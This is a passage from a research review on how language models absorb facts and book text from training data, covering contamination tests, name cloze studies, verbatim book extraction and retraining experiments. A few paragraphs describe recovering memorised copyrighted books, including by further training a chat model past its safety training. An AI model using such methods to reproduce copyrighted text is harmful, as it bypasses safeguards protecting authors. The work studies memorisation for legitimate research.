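Popularity predicted GPT-4's success only before the cut-off. If popular problems were simply easier, it should have predicted success afterwards too. This is better evidence of exposure than a fall in the overall score, which harder problems alone could cause. The comparison is fair if anything else that links popularity to success works the same way before and after the cut-off. The intervals for GPT-3.5 Turbo overlap, so Roberts and colleagues drew a firm conclusion only about GPT-4.

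They also tested the models on Project Euler, a site of hard mathematical puzzles, by asking for the numerical answer without any code. For puzzles published before the cut-off, each one-unit increase in the logarithm raised GPT-4's odds of success by 48%. No model solved any of the 70 or so later puzzles. GPT-4 probably could not have produced many of the earlier answers without having seen them.

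The later problems may still differ in ways that matter. The paper reports no significant change in the mix of topics or difficulty ratings, but the conference slides describe many shifts in the Codeforces data as hard to disentangle. The median public test input grew from 18 characters to 38. Human difficulty ratings can't fully correct for such changes, because two problems that people find equally hard can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that models did well on problems that standard templates can solve and badly on those that need a single clever observation.

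Cut-off dates are also inexact. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a little later data, and *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) points out that a stated cut-off does not show which documents a model was trained on. If later problems were in the training data, results from before and after the cut-off would usually look more alike, so this is more likely to hide an effect than to create one.

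The bigger difficulty here is that secondary coverage also grows with time. People have had years to write tutorials and discussions about an old problem, as well as to post copies and solutions, while the training data contains none of these for problems published after the cut-off. The GitHub count doesn't separate them either, since a repository that names a problem may contain a full solution or just a link. So the study is good evidence that GPT-4 had seen relevant material, but it doesn't show which kind. A better test would use texts that people had discussed long before the cut-off but that only became available after it, such as old books that Project Gutenberg added later.

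### Newer models

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo are now outdated, and results for newer models are mixed. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 multi-step problems. The papers appeared between May 2023 and June 2025, a period that includes dates before and after the cut-offs of the eight models tested. On average, the models did 2.2 percentage points better on problems from after their cut-offs (95% interval 0.6 to 3.8). The researchers suggest that recent papers may contain more trivial results, which would make later problems easier.

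They then blanked out words in the abstracts of 400 of the same papers and asked three of the models to fill them in. Accuracy was lower on papers from after the cut-off, by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 1.5 for Llama 4 Scout and 2.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With about 2,000 blanks, differences of this size could easily be chance. Three older models showed larger drops, of 3.5 to 5.3 points, on a different set of papers. Even those drops needn't come from memory of the abstracts. A model may find the blanks in a new paper harder because it has read less secondary coverage of the paper's subject.

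Their experiment with LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems, is more informative about direct exposure. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on problems published after their training cut-offs, but the clear drop disappeared when o4-mini reworded the problems so that the same solutions still worked. Rewording should matter more if the models had partly relied on recognising the original text than if the later problems were just harder.

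Zhang and colleagues also checked 40 papers they knew were in an OLMo model's training data. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected a particular answer, to rank a sample of 10,000 documents. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. A model trained on a paper can therefore show no drop at the cut-off if the questions are worded differently enough from the paper.

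Other recent comparisons provide only weak evidence. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI agents could rediscover published research findings. An agent using GPT-5 scored 61.8 on easy tasks from before the model's cut-off and 61.6 on easy tasks from after it. The before and after scores were 38.6 and 31.7 on medium tasks, and 18.2 and 22.5 on hard ones. The margins of error were wide. *LongSocialBench* (2026) found no systematic advantage for older discussions across 18 models. However, its older discussions came from Stack Exchange and its newer ones from Hacker News, so the two groups differed in website as well as date.

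Comparing scores from before and after the training cut-off is more useful when the comparison also includes popularity. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested GPT-4o on programming tasks in four languages. In Java, it solved 52.0% of the tasks from before the cut-off but only 32.8% of the later ones. In Scala, it solved 35.8% and 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data, its scores were low throughout and didn't fall. If the later tasks were just harder, scores should have fallen in every language, so the pattern suggests that GPT-4o had learned from solutions to the earlier tasks in Java and Scala. But the OCaml and Haskell scores may have been too low to fall much.

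### One model for each year of the web

A cut-off gives one dividing line per model. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead used eight point-in-time models, each trained on a different year's crawl of the web, from 2017 to 2024. The models share a design, a training recipe and a size of 4 billion parameters, so differences in their predictions should come mainly from the data. However, the year is when a crawler collected the pages, and each crawl contains plenty of older material.

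For 16,239 multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the penalty, −log *p* averaged over tokens, that each yearly model incurred on the question and its correct answer. They then calculated

temporal variability score = standard deviation of the eight penalties / mean of the eight penalties.

A high score means that a model's ability to predict the item depends a lot on which year's pages it trained on.

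To check that the score responds to the data as intended, the researchers built an artificial corpus with eight eras and trained a small model on each. They kept the total evidence for each answer fixed and varied only how it was spread across the eras. Spreading it unevenly raised the average score from 0.229 to 0.351, and the score rose in all five repetitions. A constant mixture of conflicting evidence didn't raise it. This is good evidence that the score can detect a change in what the corpus supports, at least in a tiny artificial setting.

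The researchers then followed six other models through pretraining. At first the models did about equally well on high- and low-scoring items, but by the end they did better on the high-scoring items in 34 of 36 comparisons, by an average of 7.3 points on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect performance scores 100. Much of this gap came from differences in how difficult the items were. After the researchers adjusted for how well the yearly models predicted and answered the items, the gap shrank to 1.4 points, and the models did better on high-scoring items in only 22 of the 36 comparisons.

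Su and colleagues also compared the score with frequency. In a sample of 25.7 billion tokens from one OLMo model's training data, they counted short phrases ending in each correct answer. They used these counts to predict how much the model's preference for the right answer grew between 83 billion and 2,457 billion tokens of training. This preference grew more for rarer answers, perhaps because the model had already learned many of the common ones. Answer frequency was the strongest predictor, but it explained only about 2% of the variation left over by the other predictors, and the variability score added about 0.1%.

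This 2% is far below the 60% that Jiang and colleagues reported for co-occurrence counts, partly because their figure was for groups of facts rather than single items. The sample also covers only about 1% of the training run, and phrase counts miss answers that are worded differently, so 2% probably understates how much frequency matters.

Leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation for the scores. If copies had entered later crawls, the yearly models should have become better at predicting the correct answers after each set of questions came out, between 2018 and 2021. A difference-in-differences analysis found no such improvement, and the penalties instead rose very slightly. But the web's background discussion changes from year to year along with its direct statements of fact, so even a perfect variability score would reflect both kinds of exposure.

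### Which name comes first

All these comparisons are between different items. One way to avoid this is to test a single fact in two directions. If Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul, then Raul has a sibling named Diego. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* reports that an OLMo model with 13 billion parameters recognised the fact when the statement named Diego first but not when it named Raul first.

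The researchers tested this more widely with four relationships that run both ways: marriage, being siblings, sharing a border and being twin towns. They paired names that appear at least 100,000 times in the Dolma corpus with names that appear fewer than 1,000 times, and asked a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model whether each fact was true. The model recognised 71% of marriages when the famous name came first and 45% when the obscure name came first. For siblings, it recognised 79% and 68%. The order made no significant difference for borders in this group, but the model recognised only about 14% of them either way.

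The gap shrank as the rarer name became more common. For siblings, it fell from 11 points to 5 and then to less than 1 as the rarer name's count rose towards 100,000. When both names were common, order made no significant difference for any of the four relationships.

Each pair involves the same fact and the same two people or places, so neither the fact's difficulty nor the names' popularity can explain the gap. But the comparison assumes that the model is equally willing to say yes to both wordings. The researchers counted only yes answers to true statements, so a habit of saying yes whenever a famous name comes first would produce the same result. Asking about people who are not siblings or spouses would test for that habit.

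The researchers suggest this happens because famous names tend to be the subjects of sentences and obscure names the objects, so a model more often learns to predict the obscure name after the famous one than the reverse. This explanation is plausible but a conjecture, because they counted total mentions rather than how often each name was a subject or an object.

If they are right, a sentence can be direct exposure for one question and do little for the reverse question. A page that says Diego has a brother named Raul teaches a model to complete sentences about Diego. It may help with a question that starts with Raul no more than secondary coverage would, yet the two questions look equally well supported when measured by co-occurrence count.

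## Books and the talk about books

Novels are better than facts about people or places for separating direct exposure from secondary coverage. A famous novel under copyright can have plenty of discussion online but little of its text, whereas most pages about a person or place state some facts about it.

A language model can learn a book's wording, its gist, or both. It has learned the wording if it can reproduce passages, and the gist if it can report the plot, characters and setting. It can learn the wording only from copies or quotations of the text, but it can also learn the gist from study guides, reviews or articles about a film adaptation. Most studies of books were designed to test wording, but one of the best known used a test that a model can partly pass with the gist alone.

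### The name cloze test

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested which novels ChatGPT and GPT-4 could recall, using a "name cloze" task in which the model fills in a missing name. They took 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020. Each passage was 40 to 60 tokens long and contained only one name, a character's, which they masked. In a passage from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, the masked character goes to the farm with his family to plant yams after heavy rain, and the answer is Okonkwo. In the prompt, they told the model that the passage was in its training data and that it had to guess.

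Such a passage gives few clues to the right name. One of the researchers took the test without looking anything up and got nothing right. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would be right 0.6% of the time.

GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% on the first Harry Potter book and 57% on *1984*, but close to zero on most books.

One result suggests that the test can detect a book's text in training data. BERT, an older and much smaller model, scored about zero on nearly every book but 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. The researchers then searched BookCorpus, one of BERT's training sources, and found the novel there, although BookCorpus's creators had described the collection as free books by unpublished authors.

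### Copies, quotations and study guides

To measure each book's presence on the web, Chang and colleagues took ten consecutive words from each of ten random passages and counted exact matches in Google, Bing and two public training corpora. The rank correlation between Google matches and GPT-4's accuracy was 0.74 for books from before 1928, which are out of copyright in the United States, and 0.37 for later books.

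The researchers counted matches to a book's wording, so a review that discusses Harry Potter at length without quoting one of the ten strings adds nothing to the count. This makes the count a rough measure of direct exposure to the text rather than of fame. We would expect the correlation if models learn a book's wording from copies and quotations of it.

Quotations from books are hard to separate from discussion of them, because the two often appear together on the web. Among the sites with the most matches for copyrighted books were Goodreads, where readers post reviews (234 matches), and three sites for students: Course Hero (197), Quizlet (181) and LitCharts (148). The researchers chose the passages at random, so a good deal of the ordinary text of copyrighted novels must be on the web in short pieces, much of it inside reviews, flashcards and study guides. A novel that schools assign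 gains both quotations and commentary, often on the same page. Chang and colleagues suspect that a book's popularity is a hidden cause of both its web matches and the models' accuracy on it.

Poems give a slight hint about whether copies of a text or writing about it matter more for learning its wording. In *The Chatbot and the Canon*, D'Souza and Mimno (2023) asked ChatGPT for 240 poems by 60 poets, and it returned about 70 of the poems more or less correctly. The best predictor of success was whether the poet appeared in the 1983 edition of *The Norton Anthology of Poetry*, a collection widely used in teaching. The length of the poet's Wikipedia page was a weaker predictor. Wikipedia length measures writing about the poet, while a place in the anthology probably means more copies of the poems in circulation. But it also means more essays about them, so the result doesn't fully separate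 the two kinds of exposure.

### The same test on open models

Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024), in *Remember to Forget*, gave the same passages to seven freely available models. Most of the scores were very low:

| Books | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels from before 1923 | 24.4% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
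| Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Training Mistral 7B further on examples of the task raised its average only from 0.83% to 0.89%, so misunderstood instructions are not the main reason for the low scores.

They also compared accuracy with the web matches Chang and colleagues had counted. Across all the books, the rank correlation was about 0.55 for GPT-4, 0.3 for the larger Mixtral model, 0.1 for OLMo-7B and roughly zero for the Pythia models. A model that gets fewer than one passage in a hundred right scores zero on most books, and one or two lucky guesses decide the order of the rest. No measure of popularity could correlate strongly with such a ranking, so the low figure for OLMo doesn't show that web presence matters less for it.

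Newer models seem to follow the same pattern. *OWL* (2025), which ran the test on books in several languages, reports high scores for *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men* but almost none for less prominent works.

### Four novels during training

Zhang and colleagues tried to find out whether a model learned a book from a full copy or from scattered excerpts. A final score can't show this, so they ran the name cloze test on OLMo-7B at 14 checkpoints during pretraining. They tested two novels in the public domain, the famous *Pride and Prejudice* and the little-read *The Mysteries of Udolpho*, and two in copyright, J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Silmarillion* and Chaim Potok's less popular *The Chosen*.

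OLMo's scores on the two public-domain novels rose noticeably late in training, between steps 450,000 and 557,000. Its scores on the two copyrighted novels changed more gradually. By step 50,000, it could fill in a name from *The Silmarillion*. The researchers suggest that training reached the full texts of the public-domain novels near the end, because the Dolma corpus lists its books last, while excerpts from the copyrighted novels appeared throughout. They conclude that excerpts can produce some memorisation even when the corpus lacks the full text.

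The conclusion is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. It used only four books, and the researchers inferred the order of the data because they couldn't find a record of which checkpoint corresponded to which part of Dolma. Their inference is probably wrong. According to *OLMo*, the developers cut the corpus into pieces of 2,048 tokens and shuffled them, so dozens of pieces of *Pride and Prejudice* would have been spread across the whole run.

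The late rise may come from training on the same novels a second time. The developers used a sample of 2 trillion tokens and then started a second pass through it in a new order. Ai2 lists about 2.5 trillion training tokens for this model, which puts the start of the second pass near step 450,000, at about the time of the rise. The learning rate was also falling, which could have helped the model retain what it was trained on last. Neither explains why scores rose only for the public-domain novels, since any excerpts from the others would also have been repeated. With scores this low, though, the rise may amount to a few passages per book.

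Shuffling also weakens the argument about *The Silmarillion*. If the corpus contained a pirated copy, pieces of it would have appeared from early in training through to the end, just as excerpts would. Searching Dolma for the book's text would be a better test, and the developers have released what is needed to reconstruct every training batch.

### Recognising a book and guessing the name

Zhang and colleagues noticed a more general weakness in the name cloze test while running it. A model may recognise which book a passage comes from and then guess the main character. Passages from Harry Potter mention Quidditch and Muggles, and the software that removed passages containing other names missed some with "Hogwarts" and "Voldemort". One passage is in the dialect of Hagrid, the gamekeeper. A model trained only on plot summaries and fan discussions could recognise all of these.

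The main character was the right answer for 29.48% of the English passages. A model that recognised every book and always named its main character would therefore score about 29%, while GPT-4 averaged 6.8%. GPT-4 scored much higher than 29% on some books, but the share of passages with the main character as the answer must vary from book to book. In *Alice*, most of the other characters go by descriptions such as the Queen or the Mouse, so "Alice" is probably the answer to nearly every item. A score of 98% on that book is therefore weak evidence of memory for its wording. A fairer test would compare each score with the score from always giving that book's most common name.

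ChatGPT's answers for *The Silmarillion* are an example of this guessing. The book is a set of myths about the distant past of the world of *The Lord of the Rings*. Melkor, its great villain, was the right answer to eight passages, but ChatGPT never gave his name. Four times it answered "Aragorn", the name of a hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, which was never the right answer. ChatGPT had apparently recognised Tolkien's world and picked one of its most famous characters.

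Chang and colleagues had found a similar tendency in other novels. When ChatGPT and GPT-4 got a name wrong, they were more likely to give one associated with the books they had memorized best than with those they had memorized least.

A model that recognises a book can also draw on what other people have written about it. Chang and colleagues showed GPT-4 a 250-word passage from each novel and asked for the year of publication. Its average error was 0.6 years for the tenth of books with the highest name cloze scores and 14.5 years for the tenth with the lowest. The researchers point out that the model may have identified a passage as *Pride and Prejudice* and then recalled the date separately. If so, it needed some familiarity with the text to identify the book, but could have learned the date from an encyclopedia.

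In a test that leaves less room for guessing, Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT the first ten tokens of a passage and counted how many of the next ten it reproduced. Its score on *The Silmarillion* was lower than its name cloze result would suggest, which fits the guessing explanation. ChatGPT scored 0.005 on the baseline, an unpublished Chinese novel in machine translation. The lowest score among the four published novels was 0.038. The pilot covered only four books, but continuing a passage is clearly a better test of memory for wording than supplying a name.

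### Old books that went online late

In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) used a stricter version of this test on 32 books from Project Gutenberg. They gave Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, 500 tokens of a book and compared the 30 tokens it produced next with the original. Their main measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. They repeated this throughout each book and took the median.

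The chat version of the model reproduced almost nothing at first. After further training on 500 to 1,000 passages from other books, it reproduced much of the wording, and its score on *Alice* rose to about 0.9. The developers' safety training had evidently made the text harder to retrieve without removing it, so a chat model's low score is poor evidence that the model never learned the book.

After this extra training, the scores correlated at 0.5 with the number of ratings each book had on Goodreads. *The Communist Manifesto* scored 0.95 and *Romeo and Juliet* 0.76. Ma and colleagues think that popular books have more copies online, but ratings are only a rough guide to the number of copies. In a smaller experiment, the version of Llama 3.1 without chat training reproduced five books well, including *The First Book of Adam and Eve*, which had just 344 ratings. Many sites may host this old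 religious text even though few people rate it.

The sample also includes books that Project Gutenberg released after the model's December 2023 cut-off. In principle, these could show whether a model can learn the wording of a well-known old book from text about the book alone.

The books from after the cut-off all scored low, but there were only five. Three had no Goodreads ratings and one had a handful, so the model probably had almost no discussion of them to learn from. Two obscure books from before the cut-off also scored low, and Ma and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this was because the books were unpopular or missing from the training data. Only the fifth later book, which had thousands of ratings, can test whether discussion of a book is enough for a high score when the text is missing from the training data. Even that book's text may have been on other sites before Project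 Gutenberg released it. The comparison supports almost no conclusion as it stands, but it is worth repeating with fifty well-known books.

### Whole books and famous quotations

The most detailed measurements come from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. The researchers moved through each of 200 books ten characters at a time. At each position they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50:

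*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀,

where each factor is the probability of one correct token, given all the text before it. They counted the 50 tokens as memorised if *p* was at least 0.1%. This sounds lenient, but it requires an average probability of about 87% for every token. A book's coverage is the share of its text that falls within at least one memorised stretch.

To check for false alarms, they ran the procedure on books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training data ended. In one of these, a novel, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations passed the threshold. Chance matches are therefore very unlikely to explain the results.

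Coverage varied widely between books. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it was about 96% for the first Harry Potter book, 49% for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, and less than 0.4% for Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The model could generate nearly the whole Harry Potter book from the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D". It had memorised only about 0.6% of passages in a random sample from the same collection. The researchers picked half of the 200 books by hand, partly to include very popular and very obscure ones, so the spread is not typical of books in general.

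All 200 books came from Books3, which was in the training data of every Llama model tested, so the model was trained on at least one full copy each of *Sandman Slim* and Harry Potter. A single copy is not enough to make a model memorise a novel. Harry Potter probably had many more copies and quotations elsewhere in the data, but it also had far more discussion, and these measurements can't separate the two effects. Separating them would take an experiment, such as inserting popular and unpopular passages at equal rates or testing verbatim completion after removing documents.

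The developer's choices matter as well. DeepSeek and Qwen models about the size of Llama had only 4% and 6% coverage of *The Alchemist*. Results for commercial models also vary. *Extracting books from production language models* reports recovering almost all of two copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of its attempts on copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text.

A model can learn some of a book's wording from pages about the book, but apparently only the parts those pages quote. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the researchers found only four short passages that Phi 4 could reproduce. These were widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. In Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the seven largest models could all reproduce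 the same two passages, which contain famous lines that appear all over the web.

A low coverage figure can be misleading because, as with obscure facts, a model may have stored much more of a book than it can retrieve from a short prompt. Llama 3.1's coverage of *Beloved* was about 12.5% when it had 50 tokens to continue from, but nearly 80% when it had 800. Phi 4, however, could not reproduce Coates's own prose even with longer prompts.

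### Knowing the plot without the words

*CopyBench* (2024) measured literal copying separately from non-literal copying, which reproduces a work's content in different words. Training models to follow instructions could reduce literal copying, but in some models it left non-literal copying unchanged or increased it. A developer who checks only for repeated text could therefore miss much of what a model still knows about a book.

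Asking a model to summarise a book from memory directly tests whether it knows the gist. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models*, had six models do this five times for each of 50 famous books. The same models then scored the summaries from 1 to 10 by comparing them with summaries from the study-guide site SparkNotes. Most books averaged between 6 and 7, and *Pride and Prejudice* had the highest average, 7.46.

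These scores are rough. As a judge, Mistral 7B gave an average of 8.8, while the two strictest judges gave 5.4. A summary with serious mistakes can also get a middling score. One summary of *Brave New World* got 5 out of 10 even though its ending was invented and left out the main character's suicide.

Still, the summary results differ from the name cloze results. GPT-4 could fill in names far more often in novels from before 1923 than in most kinds of later fiction. Coronado-Blázquez found no significant difference by year in how well models summarised books, although more than half of the 50 books appeared after 1928. We would expect this if models need access to the text to learn a book's wording but can learn its plot from study guides and reviews, which exist for famous books of any age. But the two studies used different models and books, and the summary scores may be too noisy to show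 a modest difference.

Phi 4 allows a more direct comparison because it was one of the six models. It averaged better than Llama 3.1 8B, which had trained on Books3, a collection that includes *1984*, *Beloved*, *The Handmaid's Tale* and the first Harry Potter book. Phi 4 could evidently write passable summaries without having seen the full text of copyrighted novels. However, it has nearly twice as many parameters as Llama, and the averages also cover 23 older books whose full text it may well have seen. Scores for the copyrighted novels alone would be much better evidence.

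Summaries that language models write from memory leave things out. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries of 25 classics that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from memory with summaries the same models wrote from the full text. Each book had five summaries of each kind, which made 25 pairs, and a judging model chose the more complete summary in each pair. The full-text summaries usually won, often by more than 20 pairs. In some tests, however, the summaries from memory did better on *Ulysses*, *Hamlet*, *The Divine Comedy* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, partly because the models handled difficult or very long texts badly. For example, some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete.

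All 25 classics are in the public domain, and the models had almost certainly trained on both the books and a great deal of commentary. The study therefore can't show whether the models remembered the plots from the books or from the commentary. It does suggest that training on a novel, probably many times, doesn't give a model as detailed a grasp of the story as reading the novel in the prompt can.

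A model's mistakes about a novel can show where it learned about the story. If it describes events that happen only in an adaptation, it can't have learned them from the novel. Coronado-Blázquez reports such a case for Philip K. Dick's *The Man in the High Castle*. He had told the models not to use film or television versions, but he says that a DeepSeek model clearly based its summary on the Amazon series.

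The evidence he prints for this is thin. It is Llama 3.1 8B's review of the summary, which describes a plot about an amateur scientist who builds a time machine. That plot looks more like invention than like the series. Better evidence is the review's complaint that the summary leaves out a sought-after film called *The Grasshopper Lies Heavy*. In Dick's novel it is a book, and the television series turned it into film reels. Llama 3.1 8B had a summary of the novel to compare against, but this detail seems to have come from training text about the series.

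## Removing documents and training again

Two books that differ in popularity usually differ in other ways too. Counterfactual retraining avoids this problem by comparing two models on the same questions. Researchers train one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without certain documents. If only the first model correctly answers where Dante was born, neither his fame nor the difficulty of the question can explain the difference, because both models were asked the same question.

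Removing documents and training again gives better evidence of cause and effect than a frequency-performance curve, but it measures only what the removed documents added to the rest of the corpus. If two web pages state Dante's birthplace and either would have been enough for the model to learn it, removing one changes nothing, even though a model trained on both may have learned from that page.

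### What retraining costs

Every comparison needs at least one extra training run, and measuring small effects takes many. *Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) measured the effect of a single passage by training 32 models of 124 million parameters each, using eight random starting points and four versions of the data. The versions differed only in one of the 256 rows of text in a single batch, at step 200 of 9,536. Two versions each had a different 194-token passage of ordinary prose in that row.

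Fifty steps later, the models trained on a passage gave each of its tokens about 4% more probability, on average, than the models trained on the other passage. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect a difference for either passage, although they could have missed effects of up to about 2.5% for one and 8% for the other. The result of a removal experiment can therefore depend on when researchers test the model.

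Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining, which takes less compute. However, Speck and Shepard cite earlier work that found these estimates do not approximate the result of retraining without one example. *DATE-LM* (2025) uses retraining to check such estimates. The researchers planted false facts in the training data, for example by changing "Italy" to "Canada". They used several methods to rank the training examples by influence, removed the top ten for each entity, and retrained. The model repeated the false facts less often when they chose the examples with influence estimates than when they used simpler methods.

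### Trivia questions with and without their documents

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether the relationship they found between frequency and performance was causal. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte corpus of English web pages. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each of their frequency groups, deleted every document that named both the question entity and the answer entity, and trained a new model on the rest.

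The deletions removed about 30% of C4. Nearly all of the deleted documents must have come from the common questions, since the 100 rarest had at most ten documents each, or 1,000 in total. The new model did much worse than the original on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletions, but only slightly worse on those that had few.

The drop on rare facts is small because of a floor effect, in which scores start so low that they have little room to fall. It doesn't show that models can learn these facts without relevant documents. Suppose the original model correctly answers 4 of the 100 rarest questions and 60 of the 100 most common, and the new model misses half of those in each group. Accuracy falls by 2 points on the rare questions and by 30 on the common ones, even though the documents mattered equally to both. A fairer test would use only questions that the original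 model answered correctly. Some of those answers would be lucky guesses, though, so researchers would also need to know how many of the same questions a second model misses when it trains on the original data.

The new model also had less text to learn from and trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The researchers tried to allow for this by looking only at the questions whose documents they had removed, but a model that is worse in general will probably be worse on those questions too. A better control would be a third model trained without a random 30% of the corpus. Still, a slight overall decline is unlikely to explain most of a large drop on those questions.

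In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) included a random control in a smaller experiment. They further trained an English model with 572 million parameters on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, then tested it in Persian on 500 facts. For each fact, the model chose between the right answer and four similar wrong ones, so guessing would score 20%.

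| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | none | 46.6% |
| Without random sentences | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| No Persian training | – | 26.0% |

The random removals left in every sentence that named a subject or an answer. They made no real difference to the score, while removing about the same amount of text about the subjects lowered it by 14 points. This suggests that losing text matters little in itself, at least when the loss is 8% of the corpus rather than 30%.

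The way Kandpal and colleagues chose which documents to remove is the main weakness of their experiment for separating direct exposure from secondary coverage. Only about a third of the documents they checked by hand answered the question, so the deletions also removed much other writing about the same people and places. The drop in accuracy shows that the removed documents mattered as a group, but not which of them mattered.

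### Rewriting a short stretch of training

Retraining from the beginning is unnecessary if researchers want to know only what a model learned from one part of its data. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, retrained two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, over short stretches early in training. They used 12 kinds of fact, such as the capital of a country or the maker of a product, and had the models choose from a list of possible answers. Their method had four steps:

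1. They found facts that the model had just learned. A fact counted if the model got it wrong at every earlier checkpoint, right at this one, and right at every later one up to a set point (step 10,000 for the smaller model and 30,000 for the larger).
2. They searched the training text between this checkpoint and the previous one for documents that named both the subject and the answer of any of these facts.
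3. They replaced those documents with unrelated ones from the next stretch of training. More than 96% of the replacements had exactly the same number of tokens as the originals.
4. They went back to the previous checkpoint, trained the model on the altered stretch, and tested it again.

Because the replacements kept the amount of text the same, the altered model trained for as many steps as the original. The researchers trained five times on each version of the data, including the unaltered one. Even runs on identical data gave different results, which the researchers attribute to the way training is spread over many chips.

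The researchers did this for two stretches of each model's training. Replacing the documents that named both entities changed only 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents in a stretch. Accuracy on the newly learned facts fell every time but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always picks the most common answer for that kind of fact. Replacing every document that named either entity, which was 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents, suppressed learning completely in all four stretches.

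Adding documents had the opposite effect. The researchers took facts that the model had originally learned one stretch later and moved the matching documents earlier in training. The model then learned many of these facts early, though not all. Replacing the matched documents with others that expressed the same kind of fact about different entities lowered accuracy about as much as replacing them with unrelated documents, so a page about the capital of France apparently does little to teach a model the capital of Greece.

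Accuracy on all the other facts barely changed in any of these experiments, so it is unlikely that the altered text made the models worse overall. But this control group includes facts the model had known for some time, which may be harder to dislodge than new ones, and facts it had not yet learned, on which accuracy could hardly fall further. A stricter test would replace the documents for half of the newly learned facts and see whether the model still learned the other half.

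### Why so many facts survived

Most of the evidence for these facts may have come earlier in training. By the end of each altered stretch, the model had completed 2,000 to 3,150 steps, and the researchers had altered only the last 150 or 500 of them, which is between 5% and 25% of its training up to that point. The earlier documents could have brought the model close to the right answer, so that it needed little more evidence.

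However, the model had also trained on the earlier documents when the researchers removed every mention of either entity, and it didn't learn the facts then. So documents that named only one of the two entities must have helped in some way. This is some of the better evidence that secondary coverage matters, but there are at least two other explanations.

One explanation is that some of these documents did state the fact. The researchers searched for exact names, so they would have missed a page that gave the subject's full name but called the answer by a nickname. Oji and colleagues had a similar problem when they removed only the sentences that named both subject and answer. If a biography introduces Albert Einstein and says two sentences later that he died in Princeton, this rule removes neither sentence. Oji and colleagues think this is why the model did much better after this removal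 than after they removed every sentence about the subject.

The other explanation is that removing documents also makes the answers rarer in training. If the word "Canada" disappears for a stretch, the model will probably come to expect it less in any context, and it might then stop choosing "Canada" even for people it still associates with the country. The stable control group is some evidence against this, because many of its questions probably had the same answers, but gains on other questions could have offset losses on those. A cleaner test would remove the documents that name the subject and keep those that name only the answer.

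Oji and colleagues did something close to this by removing sentences by subject alone. When they instead replaced those sentences with neutral, uninformative ones that named the subject, accuracy fell further, from 32.4% to 28.0%. Repeating a name is evidently not enough to help. But real secondary coverage, such as an essay on Dante's exile, contains much more information than these sentences did, and the researchers suspect that repeating such similar sentences may itself have done harm.

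Nadkarni and colleagues also suggest that the models connected facts from different documents. A model might learn from one document that a company makes a product line and from another that a certain car belongs to that line. Such connections probably explain little of the gap, since the small models in Karmim and colleagues' experiments could rarely combine two facts they had not seen combined.

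Guessing from names is a more likely explanation. The test includes "Ferrari 365 is a product of Ferrari" and "Colchester Community Stadium is owned by Colchester", which a model can complete without reading about the car or the stadium. The baseline doesn't account for such guesses, because it always gives the same answer for a given kind of fact. In the Persian experiment, accuracy after training on the full corpus rose from 46.6% to 61.6% when the researchers drew the wrong answers at random instead of choosing similar ones. A Persian name suggests that someone was born in Iran but doesn't help much in choosing between five Iranian cities.

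The results may also not hold for the finished models. Nadkarni and colleagues tested each model right after the altered stretch of training. Later training text contains many more documents about the same facts, so both the losses and the gains might have disappeared by the end of training, as the effect of a single passage did in Speck and Shepard's study.

### Questions without a pair of names

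Many questions have no pair of names to search for. For example, one exam question asks what herpetologists study (reptiles and amphibians). Nadkarni and colleagues used two search methods to find documents related to such questions. BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with the question and answer, giving more weight to rare words. DPR uses a neural network to turn texts into lists of numbers and compares the lists, so it can match texts that use different words.

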